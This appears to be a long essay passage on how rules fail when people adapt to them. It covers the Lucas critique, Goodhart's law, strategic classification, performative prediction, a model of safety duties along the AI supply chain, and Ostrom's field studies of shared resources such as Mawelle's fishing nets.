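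Their main conclusion was that a model is not structural just because its builder derived it from optimising behaviour. The builder may be wrong about what people want, what constrains them or how they form expectations, in which case the supposedly fixed parameters may change with policy. Anyone who predicts the response to a new rule from a theory of rational self-interest runs the same risk.

### Interventions too modest to change beliefs

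Central banks have to forecast whether or not economists settle this dispute. Leeper and Zha (2003), in *Modest policy interventions*, offered a way to judge when a forecast based on past behaviour is good enough. They split the effect of a policy move into a direct effect, which assumes that people's beliefs about the policy regime stay the same, and the effect of any change in those beliefs, which is the subject of Lucas's critique. They call an intervention modest if it does not change those beliefs significantly.

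Leeper and Zha measure modesty by dividing the forecast direct effect by the typical size (the standard deviation) of the effects that ordinary policy surprises have over the same period. If the score is close to or beyond 2 in either direction, people may conclude that the regime has changed.

They tested the idea in a simulated economy with two regimes. The money supply grows by about 3% a year in one and 13% in the other. People see each month's growth figure but not which regime is in force, so they update their beliefs with each new figure. They start out 98% confident that they are in the low-growth regime.

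Suppose the central bank expands the money supply with surprises eight times the normal size for four months and then stops. People quickly become almost certain that the regime has changed, but they change their minds once the surprises end. Four years later, their temporary doubt about the regime has left little trace. Now suppose the central bank spreads the same total over 48 months, with surprises two-thirds of the normal size. No single month looks unusual, but confidence in the old regime gradually falls to 4%. By the end, the change in expectations has lowered output by nearly 4%, which cancels the direct boost.

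Persistence can therefore matter more than size. The gap between the regimes also matters. When Leeper and Zha used regimes closer to American experience, with money growth of 6.4% and 9.4%, the 48-month expansion barely affected people's beliefs.

Leeper and Zha also applied the measure to real decisions. In October 1990, the Federal Reserve's policy committee disagreed about whether recession or inflation was the bigger danger. They compared the actual path of interest rates over the next four months with a tighter one that would have left rates about two percentage points higher by January. The tighter policy counted as modest, with no score beyond 1.5. Yet it raised the estimated chance of a recession in 1991 from 27% to 53%, so a modest intervention can still have large effects.

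Holding the interest rate at 8.2% for four years, by contrast, scored about 7 for output. Leaving the rate alone would have disturbed people's beliefs more than raising it, because the Federal Reserve normally adjusts rates as the economy changes. A frozen rate would have been a lasting departure from that habit.

The measure assumes that people begin with firm confidence in the current regime. Leeper and Zha acknowledge that if people already suspect a change, a policy with a low score may still shift their beliefs enough to ruin the forecast.

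### Forecasting a new rule from old surprises

In 2023, McKay and Wolf proposed a method that is meant to go beyond modest interventions. An older technique imitates a new policy rule by surprising people every quarter, so they never expect the rule to continue. McKay and Wolf put all the surprises at the start, so people expect the new path from the first day.

If a rule matters for only two quarters, the economist solves two equations to find the sizes of the sudden change now and the news about the next quarter that would together make the new rule hold in both quarters. A rule that matters for many quarters requires many kinds of surprise, and economists have measured only a few.

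McKay and Wolf used only two interest-rate surprises. In one, rates change briefly, and in the other they change much more gradually. They asked how the economy would respond to a fall in the productivity of investment under five alternative policies. The two surprises were enough to approximate four of the policies quite accurately, including one that targets the total money value of output. They were not enough to approximate the fifth, a fixed interest rate.

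With this method, economists can account for expectations without relying on one complete model of the economy. But they cannot use it to measure how important the critique is. *Local projections identify the same policy counterfactuals as empirical and structural models* (2024) describes the method's main assumption as a limit on where it applies, not a resolution of the critique. The assumption is that people see the new policy as a variation within a familiar regime. If they see a new regime and rethink their decisions, their past responses may be a poor guide to how they will respond.

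Sargent pointed out in 1976 that models can fit the data equally well until policy changes, and that problem also remains. *A Note on the Identification Step* (2026) works through two such models while examining a related method by the economist Martin Beraja. Under a tougher policy on inflation, the immediate response of output to a change in demand roughly doubles in one model, from 1.70 to 3.51, while the other model gives a different answer. *DSGE as a Structured World Model* (2026) reports a similar failure in simulated economies, where prediction models trained on data from one policy regime went wrong under another. Its remedy is to recalculate people's decisions for each policy. This works in a simulation, where the researcher knows the true structure, but with real data it runs into Estrella and Fuhrer's problem that the assumed structure may be wrong.

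### When to expect a large effect

The critique is sound in principle, but how much it matters depends on the policy and the behaviour. An equation fitted to past data may still work well enough if policy stays within its usual range, or if people's decisions depend little on the policy they expect. The equation is most likely to fail when a policy change is visible, lasting and far from past practice.

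Of everything in these data, Volcker's campaign against inflation best fits that description, but even there the evidence conflicts. Leeper and Zha found that policy surprises had broadly similar effects whether or not their data included the years after 1979, while Lubik and Surico found breaks.

Some of the behaviour that matters most may never appear in the data. Vansteenberghe, drawing on Cochrane, notes that this is true of what a central bank would do in situations that do not arise. If its threat to act drastically against runaway inflation keeps inflation low, the bank never has to carry it out. The same problem affects any rule that works by deterrence.

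A new law is usually more like Volcker's campaign than a four-month change in interest rates. Legislators announce it publicly and mean it to last, so people have reason to reconsider what they do. Their response may still help the law achieve its aim, as it did with Lucas's tax credit. Expectations also adjusted in the policymaker's favour in Lubik and Surico's simulations, where bursts of expected inflation faded much faster after the switch to a tougher policy.

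## Models of rules that reward a measured proxy

A proxy is a measurable quantity that a rule uses in place of what its makers care about, such as exam results in place of learning. We can rarely tell from inflation figures who responded to a policy or why, but in a model of a rule that rewards a proxy, we can specify exactly who responds, what they give up and what they gain. The models below are simple and their results depend on their assumptions, but they show how a rule can fail even when nobody cheats, and how a rule-maker who keeps adjusting it to new data can stop making progress.

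### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

The economist Charles Goodhart stated his law in 1975, in a paper on British monetary policy. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) quotes him as writing that a pattern in past data "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The better-known version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from a 1997 article on British universities by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern. Her version is more sweeping, since Goodhart wrote only of a tendency.

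The psychologist Donald Campbell reached a similar idea while studying how to evaluate social programmes. Campbell's law, set out in *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976), holds that the more a society relies on a number to make decisions, the more pressure people will feel to corrupt the number, and the more the number will "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". The second claim goes beyond Goodhart's law, which covers only how the number becomes misleading. A school that drills its pupils for a test gets misleading scores, and it may also teach them less.

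The Lucas critique is broader than Goodhart's law or Campbell's law. Goodhart's law applies only when someone tries to use a pattern to control an outcome, and Campbell's only when a number is used in decisions that people care about. Lucas's household changed its spending because of the rebates, although the government had set no spending target. Goodhart and Campbell also expected the proxy to get worse, whereas Lucas showed that old estimates can be wrong in either direction.

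### Four ways a proxy can fail

Neither law says how the damage happens. In *Goodhart Taxonomy* (2017), Scott Garrabrant, a researcher on AI alignment, distinguished four mechanisms and illustrated them with height as a proxy for skill at basketball:

- **Regressional:** the proxy contains error, so choosing the highest scores also means choosing the luckiest errors. Height helps, but a random seven-footer would probably lose to a much shorter professional.
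- **Extremal:** the usual relationship breaks down at extreme values. The tallest person on record, Robert Wadlow, needed leg braces to walk.
- **Causal:** changing the proxy does not change the goal, because the one does not cause the other. Someone who notices that basketball players are tall and takes up the game in order to grow will be disappointed.
- **Adversarial:** people with goals of their own manipulate the proxy. Aspiring professionals may lie about their height.

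Only the adversarial effect requires strategic participants. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish cases where people already have a goal of their own and exploit the rule-maker's measure to reach it from cases where the reward itself creates the motive. An example of the latter is the story, possibly a legend, that the British in colonial India paid a bounty for dead cobras and people began breeding them. Manipulators can also use the other three mechanisms, for instance by pushing a proxy to extreme values where it no longer means much.

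The regressional effect is usually mild. Suppose a test score is ability plus random error, with a variance of 4 for ability and 1 for error. Candidates who score 10 points above average are then, on average, only 8 points above average in ability. An employer who expects 10 will overestimate their ability, but the top scorer is still the best choice.

Error can do more harm than that, even without manipulation. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses the same sum of goal and error. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the law holds only weakly. If huge errors are sufficiently more common than huge values of the goal, a higher score goes with a worse result among the top scorers.

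Disappointing results from a proxy are therefore poor evidence that anyone has gamed it. The remedy also depends on the mechanism. Garrabrant suggests correcting for regressional error with a second, independent measure, and avoiding the extremal effect by choosing high but not extreme scores. For adversarial cases he offers little beyond keeping the proxy secret. An employer can sometimes do this, but a legislature usually cannot, because people need to know what the law requires.

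### Paying to reach a pass mark

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) models the adversarial case as a game between two players, Jury and Contestant. Jury announces a rule for deciding who passes. Contestant sees the rule and can change his features before Jury applies it, but changing them lowers his payoff. Jury wants to classify him correctly by his original features.

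In an example with invented numbers, passing a licensing test is worth 10 to each candidate, and each extra point costs 2 in coaching that teaches exam tricks but no skill. Candidates will pay for up to 5 points, assuming that those who would just break even buy the coaching. The examiner wants to pass everyone who would score at least 60 without coaching.

| Score without coaching | Pass mark of 60 | Pass mark of 65 |
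|---|---|---|
| 54 | Fails | Fails |
| 57 | Pays 6 for 3 points and passes | Fails |
| 60 | Passes at no cost | Pays 10 for 5 points and passes |
| 63 | Passes at no cost | Pays 4 for 2 points and passes |
| 65 | Passes at no cost | Passes at no cost |

A pass mark of 60 lets in everyone from 55 upwards, because candidates can buy points. Raising it to 65 shuts out the unqualified candidates, so the examiner passes exactly the people she wanted to, but qualified candidates between 60 and 64 now have to buy points too. If there is one candidate at each whole score, candidates spend 30 in total under either mark, and the higher mark shifts that spending from the unqualified to the qualified. Hardt and colleagues' Jury cares only about accuracy, so it would count the higher mark as a complete success.

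The correction works only if the examiner knows what a point costs and the cost is the same for every candidate. Suppose a point costs rich candidates 1, because they already have tutors, and poor candidates 5. No single pass mark then sorts both groups correctly. With a mark of 65, for example, a rich candidate who would otherwise have scored 55 passes, and a poor one who would otherwise have scored 62 fails.

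The case for raising the mark also depends on the coaching being useless. If it taught real skill, the candidate who went from 57 to 60 would deserve to pass, and a mark of 60 would encourage people to improve. Hardt and colleagues' game does not allow for this possibility because Jury judges people by their original features.

With a single score, the examiner can find the best mark by simple arithmetic. Real classifiers often use many features, which can make the best rule extremely hard to find. Hardt and colleagues found fast, nearly optimal methods for "separable" costs, a class that includes a fixed cost per point. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that, without such restrictions, no fast method is guaranteed to find even a locally best rule, meaning one that no small change would improve. The proof assumes that P and PLS, two classes of computational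 problem, are different. A regulator could therefore know everyone's costs and goals and still be unable to calculate the best rule.

A compute threshold is the amount of training computation at which a legal rule takes effect. It gives developers the opposite incentive to a pass mark, because they may make sacrifices to stay below it.

### Refitting the rule to new data

An examiner who doesn't know how hard it is for candidates to gain a point could set a pass mark and adjust it each year after seeing the results. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) studied this process in general in *Performative Prediction*. They call a prediction performative if acting on it changes the outcome. Strategic classification is a special case.

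Suppose a bank charges more interest when it expects more defaults, and the higher payments cause some borrowers to default. The default rate is 4% plus half the rate the bank forecast. If the bank first forecasts 4%, 6% of borrowers default. It forecasts 6% the next year and 7% default, then it forecasts 7% and 7.5% default. The forecasts approach 8%, the rate at which the forecast and the resulting default rate are equal.

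Perdomo and colleagues call such a resting point performatively stable. The rule is the best fit to the data that appear when the rule is in use. A performatively optimal rule meets a more demanding test. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) sets out both definitions formally. If D(r) stands for the data that appear under rule r, they amount to this:

- Rule r is **stable** if no other rule would do better on D(r).
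- Rule r is **optimal** if no other rule s would do better on D(s).

The test for stability evaluates every alternative rule on data from the current one, as if people would not respond to the change. Lucas objected to this assumption. A designer who refits the rule repeatedly makes the same mistake each time, but the process can still converge if the mistakes become small enough.

In the bank's case, refitting settles because each extra point in the forecast adds only half a point to defaults. If it added more than one point, the forecasts would keep climbing until they hit some outside limit. Perdomo and colleagues proved more generally that refitting converges if the penalty for errors is smooth and has a single clear minimum, and the data shift little enough when the rule changes. Under their conditions, the stable rule is also close to the best one.

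Those conditions are restrictive, but *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that a broad family of learning methods, those with low "regret", reaches stability without them. Low regret means that over time a method makes hardly more errors than the best single rule chosen in hindsight. A stable rule may still be a bad one.

The survey *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (2025) points out that performative prediction assumes people's features shift smoothly instead of modelling what people want. This assumption may be useful to a designer who knows little about participants' motives, but it poorly describes how people respond to a pass mark. If passing is worth the effort of gaining at most 5 points, a candidate who is 5 points short will gain all 5, while one who is 6 points short won't try to gain any.

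The licensing test shows how refitting can go wrong. Suppose again that one candidate is at each whole score. After each test, the examiner learns who was really qualified, and she changes the pass mark only if the latest results suggest a better one.

She starts with a mark of 60. Six candidates score exactly 60, and five of them are unqualified and bought their points. Everyone who scored higher is qualified. On these results, she would have made one mistake instead of five with a mark of 61, so she raises it. But four of the five unqualified candidates buy one more point, and she makes four mistakes. The new results suggest that she would make only two mistakes with a mark of 62, but when she tries it, she makes three.

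She stops at 62. Six candidates now score exactly 62, three qualified and three not. If scores stayed the same, raising the mark to 63 would fail all six, which is no improvement. But all three qualified candidates and two of the unqualified ones would raise their scores to meet the new mark, leaving two mistakes. A mark of 65 would leave none and would be stable. She will never find it from her data, though, so she keeps making three mistakes a year.

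### Safety duties along the AI supply chain

When several firms contribute to a product, a rule aimed at one of them may lead another to do less. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025; published in *PNAS* in 2026) models this with two firms, a provider of a general AI model and a specialist that adapts the model for a particular use, such as healthcare.

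The provider moves first and chooses how much safety and performance to build in. The specialist sees the result and can add to either but reduce neither. Each firm's costs rise with the square of what it adds. Revenue rises in proportion to the product's final safety and performance, and the firms split it in a fixed ratio. They know each other's costs, and if either withdraws, both earn nothing. A regulator can set a minimum level of safety for either firm or both, and a firm that stays in the market always complies.

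In an early version of the paper, Laufer and colleagues worked through a simpler game that includes only safety. Each unit of safety brings in 1 unit of revenue, and a firm pays x² to add x units of safety. The table applies their formulas to an equal split of revenue.

| | No rule | Minimum of 0.49 for the specialist | Minimum of 1 for the specialist | Minimum of 0.5 for the provider and 1 for the specialist |
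|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety added by provider | 0.25 | 0 | 0.29 | 0.50 |
| Safety added by specialist | 0.25 | 0.49 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| Final safety | 0.50 | 0.49 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Provider's profit | 0.188 | 0.245 | 0.414 | 0.250 |
| Specialist's profit | 0.188 | 0.005 | 0 | 0.250 |

Without a rule, each firm adds 0.25 of safety, because adding more would cost it more than its half of the extra revenue. The product ends up at 0.50. A minimum of 0.49 makes the product slightly less safe, because the provider now knows that the specialist must reach 0.49 whatever it starts with. The provider can therefore add nothing and still collect half the revenue from a product with a safety of 0.49. The specialist does almost twice as much work as before for almost no profit.

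The loss of safety can be larger than in Laufer and colleagues' example. With an equal split, their formulas imply that any minimum between 0.375 and 0.50 reduces safety, by about a quarter if the minimum is just above 0.375. If the minimum is below 0.375, the provider earns more by carrying on as before.

Laufer and colleagues proved that, in the two-attribute game with these quadratic costs, some weak rule of this kind backfires whenever both firms would invest in safety and performance without regulation. A weak rule is one that requires no more than the firms would have done anyway. In simulations, the problem persisted when the firms could bargain over their shares. But if the market gave firms no reason to invest in safety, a weak rule could not backfire, because there would be no safety to lose.

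Minimum safety requirements for both firms can leave everyone better off. In the last column of the table, safety doubles and each firm's profit rises by a third. Each firm benefits from the other's safety work, but without a rule, neither can trust the other to do more than serves its own interest. The regulation commits both firms to more safety work than they could credibly promise on their own.

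In this model, the regulator measures safety perfectly and the specialist complies in full, without faking any safety test. The rule therefore fails for a different reason than the pass mark does, and better measurement would not help.

It is uncertain how far this applies to real AI companies. In Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?*, Laufer writes that the model does not measure the effect of any existing law. The model also treats the two firms' safety work as interchangeable, although he notes there that a medical software company cannot easily find weaknesses inherited from the underlying model. If the specialist's work is a poor substitute, a product could formally meet the minimum but be less safe than the model implies. Competition might instead make products safer than the model implies, since a provider that cut back on safety could lose customers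 to a rival, but Laufer and colleagues left this to future research.

### Participants who change the rule and designers who learn

In all these models, as in Lucas's, participants respond to the rule but cannot change it. In Laufer and colleagues' model, the regulator has no goals and takes no part in the game, so nobody can lobby it.

Even so, judging by their numbers, a provider would probably lobby for a minimum that binds only the specialist. A minimum of 1 for the specialist gives the same final safety with or without a minimum of 0.5 for the provider, but the provider earns 0.414 without its own minimum and 0.250 with it. In the early version, Laufer and colleagues suggested that the benefits of mutual commitment may help explain why companies publicly call for regulation. But they also observed that rules aimed only at specialists often let the provider squeeze the specialists' profits,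 which would give it a less public-spirited reason to support such rules.

The rule-makers in these models also learn very little. Hardt and colleagues' Jury knows the contestants' costs from the start and never needs to revise its rule. The designer in performative prediction revises its rule only by fitting it to the latest data, without asking why the data changed. A real examiner stuck at a mark of 62 could try 65 for a year, ask candidates what their coaching costs, or replace the written test with a practical one that is harder to coach for.

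Participants learn too. If candidates found coaching at half the price, a mark of 65 would again let in everyone from 55 upwards. These models cannot show whether the examiner could keep up, because that would depend on how quickly each side learned, and the models assume that people adjust fully before the designer's next move.

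## Field studies of shared resources: lasting and failed institutions

Models of proxies don't show whether the people under a rule adapt faster than the people who write it. In villages that share a fishery, a pasture or an irrigation canal, the two groups are often the same people, and some villages have kept records for centuries. Fisheries, pastures and canals like these are common-pool resources, which means that it is hard to keep people from using them and that whatever one user takes, such as a fish, is no longer available to others.

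In 1968 the ecologist Garrett Hardin argued in *The Tragedy of the Commons* that herders on an open pasture would each keep adding animals until they had ruined it, and that only outside intervention could stop them. Elinor Ostrom tried to find out why some communities had managed shared resources without such intervention while others had failed.

### Ostrom's search for the rules that last

In the 1980s, Ostrom and her colleagues at Indiana University collected case studies by historians, anthropologists, engineers and others, and coded them into a database. She hoped to find specific rules that the long-lived systems shared. In her chapter of *Property Rights and Land Policies* (Ingram and Hong, 2009), she recalls spending weeks rereading cases and redoing the statistics, and feeling like "a dope" because she found none.

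So Ostrom looked for more general regularities in the systems that had lasted, then checked them against the failures, since a feature that both groups shared could not explain why only some lasted. *Governing the Commons* (Ostrom, 1990) presented the result as eight "design principles". She did not assume that irrigators and fishers had these principles in mind when they made their rules.

*Coping with Tragedies of the Commons* (Ostrom, 1998) reported that no particular rule had yet shown a positive statistical relationship with performance. However, systems with no rules about who could use the resource or how they could use it consistently did badly. A community apparently needs some rules of both kinds, although nobody can say which specific ones it should adopt.

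### Eight principles and what they hold back

Ostrom explained most of the principles by the behaviour they discourage. The table restates them with the kind of adaptation that each one restrains.

| Principle | Adaptation it restrains |
|---|---|
| 1. Clear boundaries for the resource and its users | Outsiders move in and harvest without contributing |
| 2. Benefits in proportion to costs, under rules that suit local conditions | Some users take a lot and leave the work to others |
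| 3. Most users can take part in changing the rules | An elite writes rules for itself, or people exploit rules that no longer fit |
| 4. Monitors who are users or answer to them | Users cheat in secret, or guards look away |
| 5. Penalties that start small and grow | Small breaches go unnoticed and spread |
| 6. Quick, cheap ways to settle disputes | People reinterpret the rules to suit themselves |
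| 7. Outside authorities accept the users' right to organise | The losers in a local decision ask officials to overturn it |
| 8. For larger resources, several layers of organisation | One group solves its problem at another's expense |

Written rules alone will not satisfy these principles. Official maps and tourist brochures clearly show the boundaries of Guatemala's Maya Biosphere Reserve, but almost 80% of the farmers surveyed in one community in its buffer zone knew nothing about the reserve or its boundaries.

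The small penalties puzzled Ostrom. She had spent 15 years studying the police, and she had learned from the economics of crime that a penalty must be large enough to outweigh the gain from an offence, even when the chance of being caught is low. In many lasting systems, the first fine is far too small to do that. Her explanation was that most users will keep to a rule as long as they believe that others do. A small fine shows the offender that the neighbours noticed and reassures everyone else that they are not foolish to comply.

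In the hills of Nepal, Elinor Ostrom saw a cow penned in the middle of a village because its owner had broken the irrigation rules. If a farmer ignored a verbal warning, three adult members could agree to take one of his cows. The village council gave away the cow's milk until he paid a modest fee. The fee mattered less than the embarrassment, because everyone in the village knew whose cow it was.

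Monitors respond to incentives as well. On the Kirindi Oya irrigation system in Sri Lanka, local water officials used to receive a share of the farmers' crop, which gave them a reason to make sure water reached the fields. Some were vigorous and fair, while others did what the big landowners wanted. In 1958 the government replaced them with elected secretaries, who had less power and were paid from a fixed charge per acre. The secretaries regularly took farmers to court for not paying the charge, but several admitted that they took no official action over stolen water. By the mid-1970s, there had been about 200 reports of water theft, and nobody had officially pursued any of them.

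The third principle bears most directly on whether rule-makers can keep up with changing conditions. Users see the catch shrink or the canal silt up long before a distant official does. If they can also change the rule, they can respond without waiting for the official to act.

### Five centuries in Törbel

Törbel is a Swiss village of about 600 people who own their fields privately but share the alpine pasture. *Sustaining the Commons* (Anderies and Janssen, 2013), a textbook based on Ostrom's work, describes the case using research by the anthropologist Robert Netting. In 1483 the residents formally set up an association to regulate the pasture, the forests and the wastelands. An outsider who bought land in the village gained no right to this shared land.

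A regulation of 1517 barred villagers from sending more cows to the summer pasture than they could feed through the winter, and the village still enforces it. A local official could fine anyone who exceeded the quota and keep half the fine. Counting was easy, because all the cows went up together, and the number each family sent also determined how much cheese it received at the end of the season.

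The rule tied each family's claim on the shared pasture to its winter feeding capacity. A family could in principle inflate this proxy, but doing so was hard because each additional cow required another winter's hay, and meadow for growing hay was scarce.

Late marriage, high rates of celibacy and emigration also helped the rule last by keeping the population down for centuries. Törbel shows that a rule can survive a very long time among people with strong reasons to evade it, but not that this rule would have survived a population boom.

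### Turns for nets in Mawelle

The fishers of Mawelle, on the southern tip of Sri Lanka, also had a clever rule, but they undermined it while still following it. Ostrom describes their case in *Governing the Commons*, drawing on fieldwork by the anthropologist Paul Alexander.

About 300 fishers lived in the village. Most used beach seines, nets half a mile long that they hauled in from the shore. At the peak of the season, around September or October, a single haul could bring in a ton of fish. A net cost about three times an average household's yearly income and lasted five years. The beach had room for only two nets at a time, one on the harbour side and one on the rock side.

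Of the two sites, the harbour side produced the very large catches, while the rock side was more dependable when fish were few. The first haul of the morning was usually the largest, and it fetched the best price. So the fishers gave every net a place in a fixed sequence. Each net moved up the sequence to the dawn haul on the harbour side, then became next in line for the dawn haul on the rock side. In two years there, Alexander never saw a dispute about whose turn it was, although three men were murdered in that time and 17 other assaults caused serious injuries.

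The system developed when there were around 20 nets. Eight men owned each net, worked it together and split the catch equally. But the sequence assigned turns to nets rather than people, and it did not limit the number of nets.

Alexander calculated how an extra net would affect a family with two sons. With 20 nets there were 160 shares, so a man with one share received 1/160 of the year's catch. If his sons inherited the share jointly, each would get 1/320. If one son inherited it and the other helped build a twenty-first net, there would be 168 shares and each son would get 1/168. The family's portion would nearly double, while every other shareholder would lose about 5%. Adding a net made sense for any family with two sons, and the population had grown by 70% between 1901 and 1931.

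| Year | Nets | What had happened |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier system | About 20 | Each net had a good chance at the peak season |
| 1933 | 32 | A national law registered the nets and capped their number |
| 1945 | 71 | Nobody had enforced the cap |
| 1946 | 77 | An official accepted a petition for a new cap |
| Early 1960s | 84 | A few people had obtained exceptions |
| 1965 | 108 | Two politicians had helped their supporters to register more |

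Fish also became much more valuable. Prices rose fourfold between 1938 and 1941, and in the early 1940s Mawelle gained a road to the markets and a nearby ice factory. By 1945 each additional share was reducing the total return, but owning a share was still very profitable.

Many fishers petitioned the government's local agent in 1940, 1942 and 1945 to enforce the limit. He agreed in 1946, after the three largest shareholders switched to supporting the petition. Only seven nets joined the sequence over the next two decades, compared with 39 between 1933 and 1945. According to Ostrom, those seven belonged to entrepreneurs who offered officials large enough inducements.

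The cap on nets broke down in 1964. A newcomer to the business, David Mahattea, could not easily buy shares in existing nets, so he asked his member of parliament for permission to build new ones. The district revenue officer at first refused, saying there were already too many nets. On registration day, four of Mahattea's followers brought nets borrowed from another village, and after much conflict the officer ordered the nets registered. Another faction leader then backed an opposition candidate, who agreed to allow more nets and won the next election. Together, the two factions added 24 nets.

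The other fishers fought back by using the rule to skip the new nets. One family had shares in both net 84, the last of the old nets, and net 1. When its turn came, the family left net 84 on the beach and launched net 1, which restarted the sequence before the new nets could take their turns. This worked until 1966, when the owners of net 85 launched at the same moment. A brawl broke out at sea, and the boat carrying net 1 overturned. Mahattea had warned the police in advance, and three jeep-loads of them arrived and stayed for weeks to make sure the new nets got their turns. The government froze the number of nets at 108 only after this.

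With 108 nets, one share was worth 1/864 of the catch, less than a fifth of what it had been. By 1971 a net's turn fell in the peak season about one year in three, and in the other years a single share earned less than a subsistence income. Alexander calculated that a man working his own shares needed six or seven of them, in nets spaced through the sequence. Most owners had five or fewer, and the poorer owners were selling their shares to people who could afford to spread their risk.

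All five claims from the gaming thesis hold here. The fishers had designed the rule for about 20 nets, but families wanted a larger share than it gave them and could get one by building a net. The additional nets lowered the value of every turn, and the people who wanted to revise the rule could not do so in time. The case resembles the common account of Mexico City's driving ban, in which people bought extra cars, but the evidence here is far better because the government kept a register of the nets.

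The new road and the ice factory were environmental changes that contributed to the rule's failure by raising prices, which increased the reward for adding a net. If nobody had added one, the higher prices would only have made the existing owners richer.

Ostrom blames the failure on the fishers' lack of authority. They understood what was happening and had run a complicated rotation for decades. But the government had written their rotation into law in 1933, so they could no longer change it, and neither the British nor the Sri Lankan authorities had given them a local decision-making forum. Anyone who disliked the limit could appeal to officials above the village, and politicians could grant exceptions in exchange for votes.

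This account is persuasive about how the cap failed, but less so about what would have happened without interference. The three largest shareholders opposed a limit until 1946, and a village assembly under their influence might have done the same. Other villages on the same coast had similar share systems, and those closer to markets ran into the problem earlier. In most of them, one entrepreneur eventually bought all the shares and hired the fishers as labourers. Ostrom thought private ownership might have been the one workable arrangement there, but only because the government would not let villages make and enforce their own rules.

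### Threats to institutions that have lasted

*Sustaining the Commons* lists five threats to the lasting use of shared resources, following Ostrom's later work:

- rapid change from outside
- "translation failures", where newcomers learn the rules but not what they are for
- blueprint thinking, which applies the same design everywhere
- corruption and rent seeking, meaning the use of political influence to gain income at others' expense
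- a lack of larger institutions to support the local ones

Mawelle suffered from at least three of these, but they can also do damage where nobody sets out to exploit a rule. In Himachal Pradesh, in northern India, some farmers in a group of 39 irrigation systems began to earn good money away from their farms. Where irrigation no longer mattered much, the canals weren't worth maintaining and the systems collapsed. Where farming still paid, farmers reorganised the rules and their systems survived.

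Bali is the standard example of the danger of imposing a blueprint on a shared resource. Temple priests had long coordinated the island's irrigation. The Indonesian government introduced new rice varieties, artificial fertiliser and new rules without understanding that system, which caused water shortages and pest outbreaks.

Ostrom worried that people would use her principles in the same way. Anderies, Janssen and Schlager (2016) write in *Institutions and the performance of coupled infrastructure systems* that she came to regret calling them "design principles", because they were patterns or hypotheses drawn from cases, not instructions. In her chapter for Ingram and Hong, she turned them into questions, such as who monitors the system and whether those people have a reason to do it well.

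She did not think local control was a cure either. In *Coping with Tragedies of the Commons*, she warns that a local leader may run a system for his own benefit, and that some groups will adapt too slowly to save their resource. Others have seen experiments go badly and so cling to rules that used to work. She also saw a danger in revising rules too often, because a community that starts a new experiment before the last one has shown its effects learns little from either. Kling's thesis treats slow revision as the weakness, but revising too quickly can also be a mistake for a forest or a fishery, where a rule's effects may take years to appear.

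### Four parts and the links between them

In their 2004 paper on robustness, Anderies and colleagues offered a way to look for weak points before a system fails. They divide it into four parts:

- **The resource**, such as the water in a river.
- **The users**, such as farmers.
- **The infrastructure providers**, who build and run what the users share. They may be the farmers themselves, an association or a government.
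- **The infrastructure**, which includes canals and dams but also the rules in use.

They then trace eight links, including those that carry outside shocks. Floods and droughts strike the resource and the infrastructure, while price changes and political upheavals affect the users and the providers. Any link can fail. Users may take too much or leave maintenance to others, and providers may collect taxes and invest nothing.

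Information can also go wrong as it passes between parts of a system. Before the northern cod fishery collapsed, government scientists used a model and highly aggregated data to argue that the catch was sustainable. Fishers, judging by the size of their own catches, said the fishery was in grave danger.

Anderies and colleagues used Taiwan's irrigation associations to show how much depends on the link between users and providers. Farmers paid fees to 17 associations, which looked after the local canals and had a reputation for doing it well. In the early 1990s, politicians competing for rural votes argued that farmers were struggling and should not have to pay. From 1993 the government paid the fees for them.

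Nobody had meant to weaken the associations, but once farmers no longer had to pay the fee, they became less willing to volunteer for work on the canals, pay voluntary group fees or even follow what was happening there. Maintenance declined sharply and water became more expensive to supply. An irrigation official complained that fewer and fewer farmers understood their own systems or knew how to organise one another. Paying the fee had apparently also given farmers a reason to watch how the association spent the money.

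The timing fits, but Taiwan was also moving from farming to industry and services in those years, which would have weakened farmers' attachment to their canals anyway. The paper does not separate the two effects.

This framework is a checklist rather than a theory, so it does not estimate the probability that a link will fail or rank the links by importance. In Mawelle, a researcher using it would have looked beyond the fishers' well-run rotation to the officials who registered the nets.

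### Protection against one shock, exposure to another

A community that has adapted closely to familiar problems may be poorly prepared for new ones. Janssen, Anderies and Ostrom (2007) concluded this from cases in which communities had fitted their institutions to a particular pattern of variation over hundreds of years.

The Gaddi shepherds of Himachal Pradesh winter in the low hills and climb towards the snow line in summer, because no single place in their region can feed sheep and goats all year. Farmers on the way let the flocks graze on stubble in return for manure. The arrangement works very well across the seasons, but it depends on the shepherds being able to move. After 1947 the Indian government built dams and strengthened private property rights in the farming communities, which cut the shepherds off from some of their usual grazing. They had to keep their animals on less land,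 which may have contributed to erosion. The government accused them of overusing the commons.

Anderies and Janssen later described this pattern with a term from control engineering, the conservation of fragility. Engineers can prove that, for a broad class of feedback systems, a design that suppresses some disturbances must amplify others, though the designer can choose which. A car suspension that smooths out small bumps, for instance, may sway more on long, slow ones.

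The Hohokam, the archaeological case, farmed the desert of what is now southern Arizona with large networks of canals. Their irrigation society lasted for centuries and then collapsed. One plausible reading is that the canals protected farmers from ordinary shortages of rain but made more and more people depend on fixed works on a river that an unusual flood could wreck. The Hohokam left no written records, so nobody can test this reading against their own account, the way Alexander could in Mawelle.

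The word "conservation" is also too strong for the field evidence. Engineers have a theorem because they can write down the equations of their system. Nobody has equations like that for a village, so the cases support only the weaker claim that protection often has a hidden drawback. Some improvements may have only small drawbacks. For example, a quick and cheap way to settle disputes should help a community with most kinds of trouble.

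As far as anyone knows, neither the Gaddi nor the Hohokam gamed their own rules, so these are cases of environmental change rather than the decay Kling describes.

### How well the principles have held up

Since 1990, many researchers have checked the principles against their own cases. Ostrom's chapter for Ingram and Hong includes an early tally by Michael Cox, then a graduate student, who coded 33 papers according to how far their findings supported the principles:

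| Verdict | Papers |
|---|---|
| Highly supportive | 9 |
| Moderately supportive | 15 |
| Neutral | 4 |
| Moderately negative | 4 |
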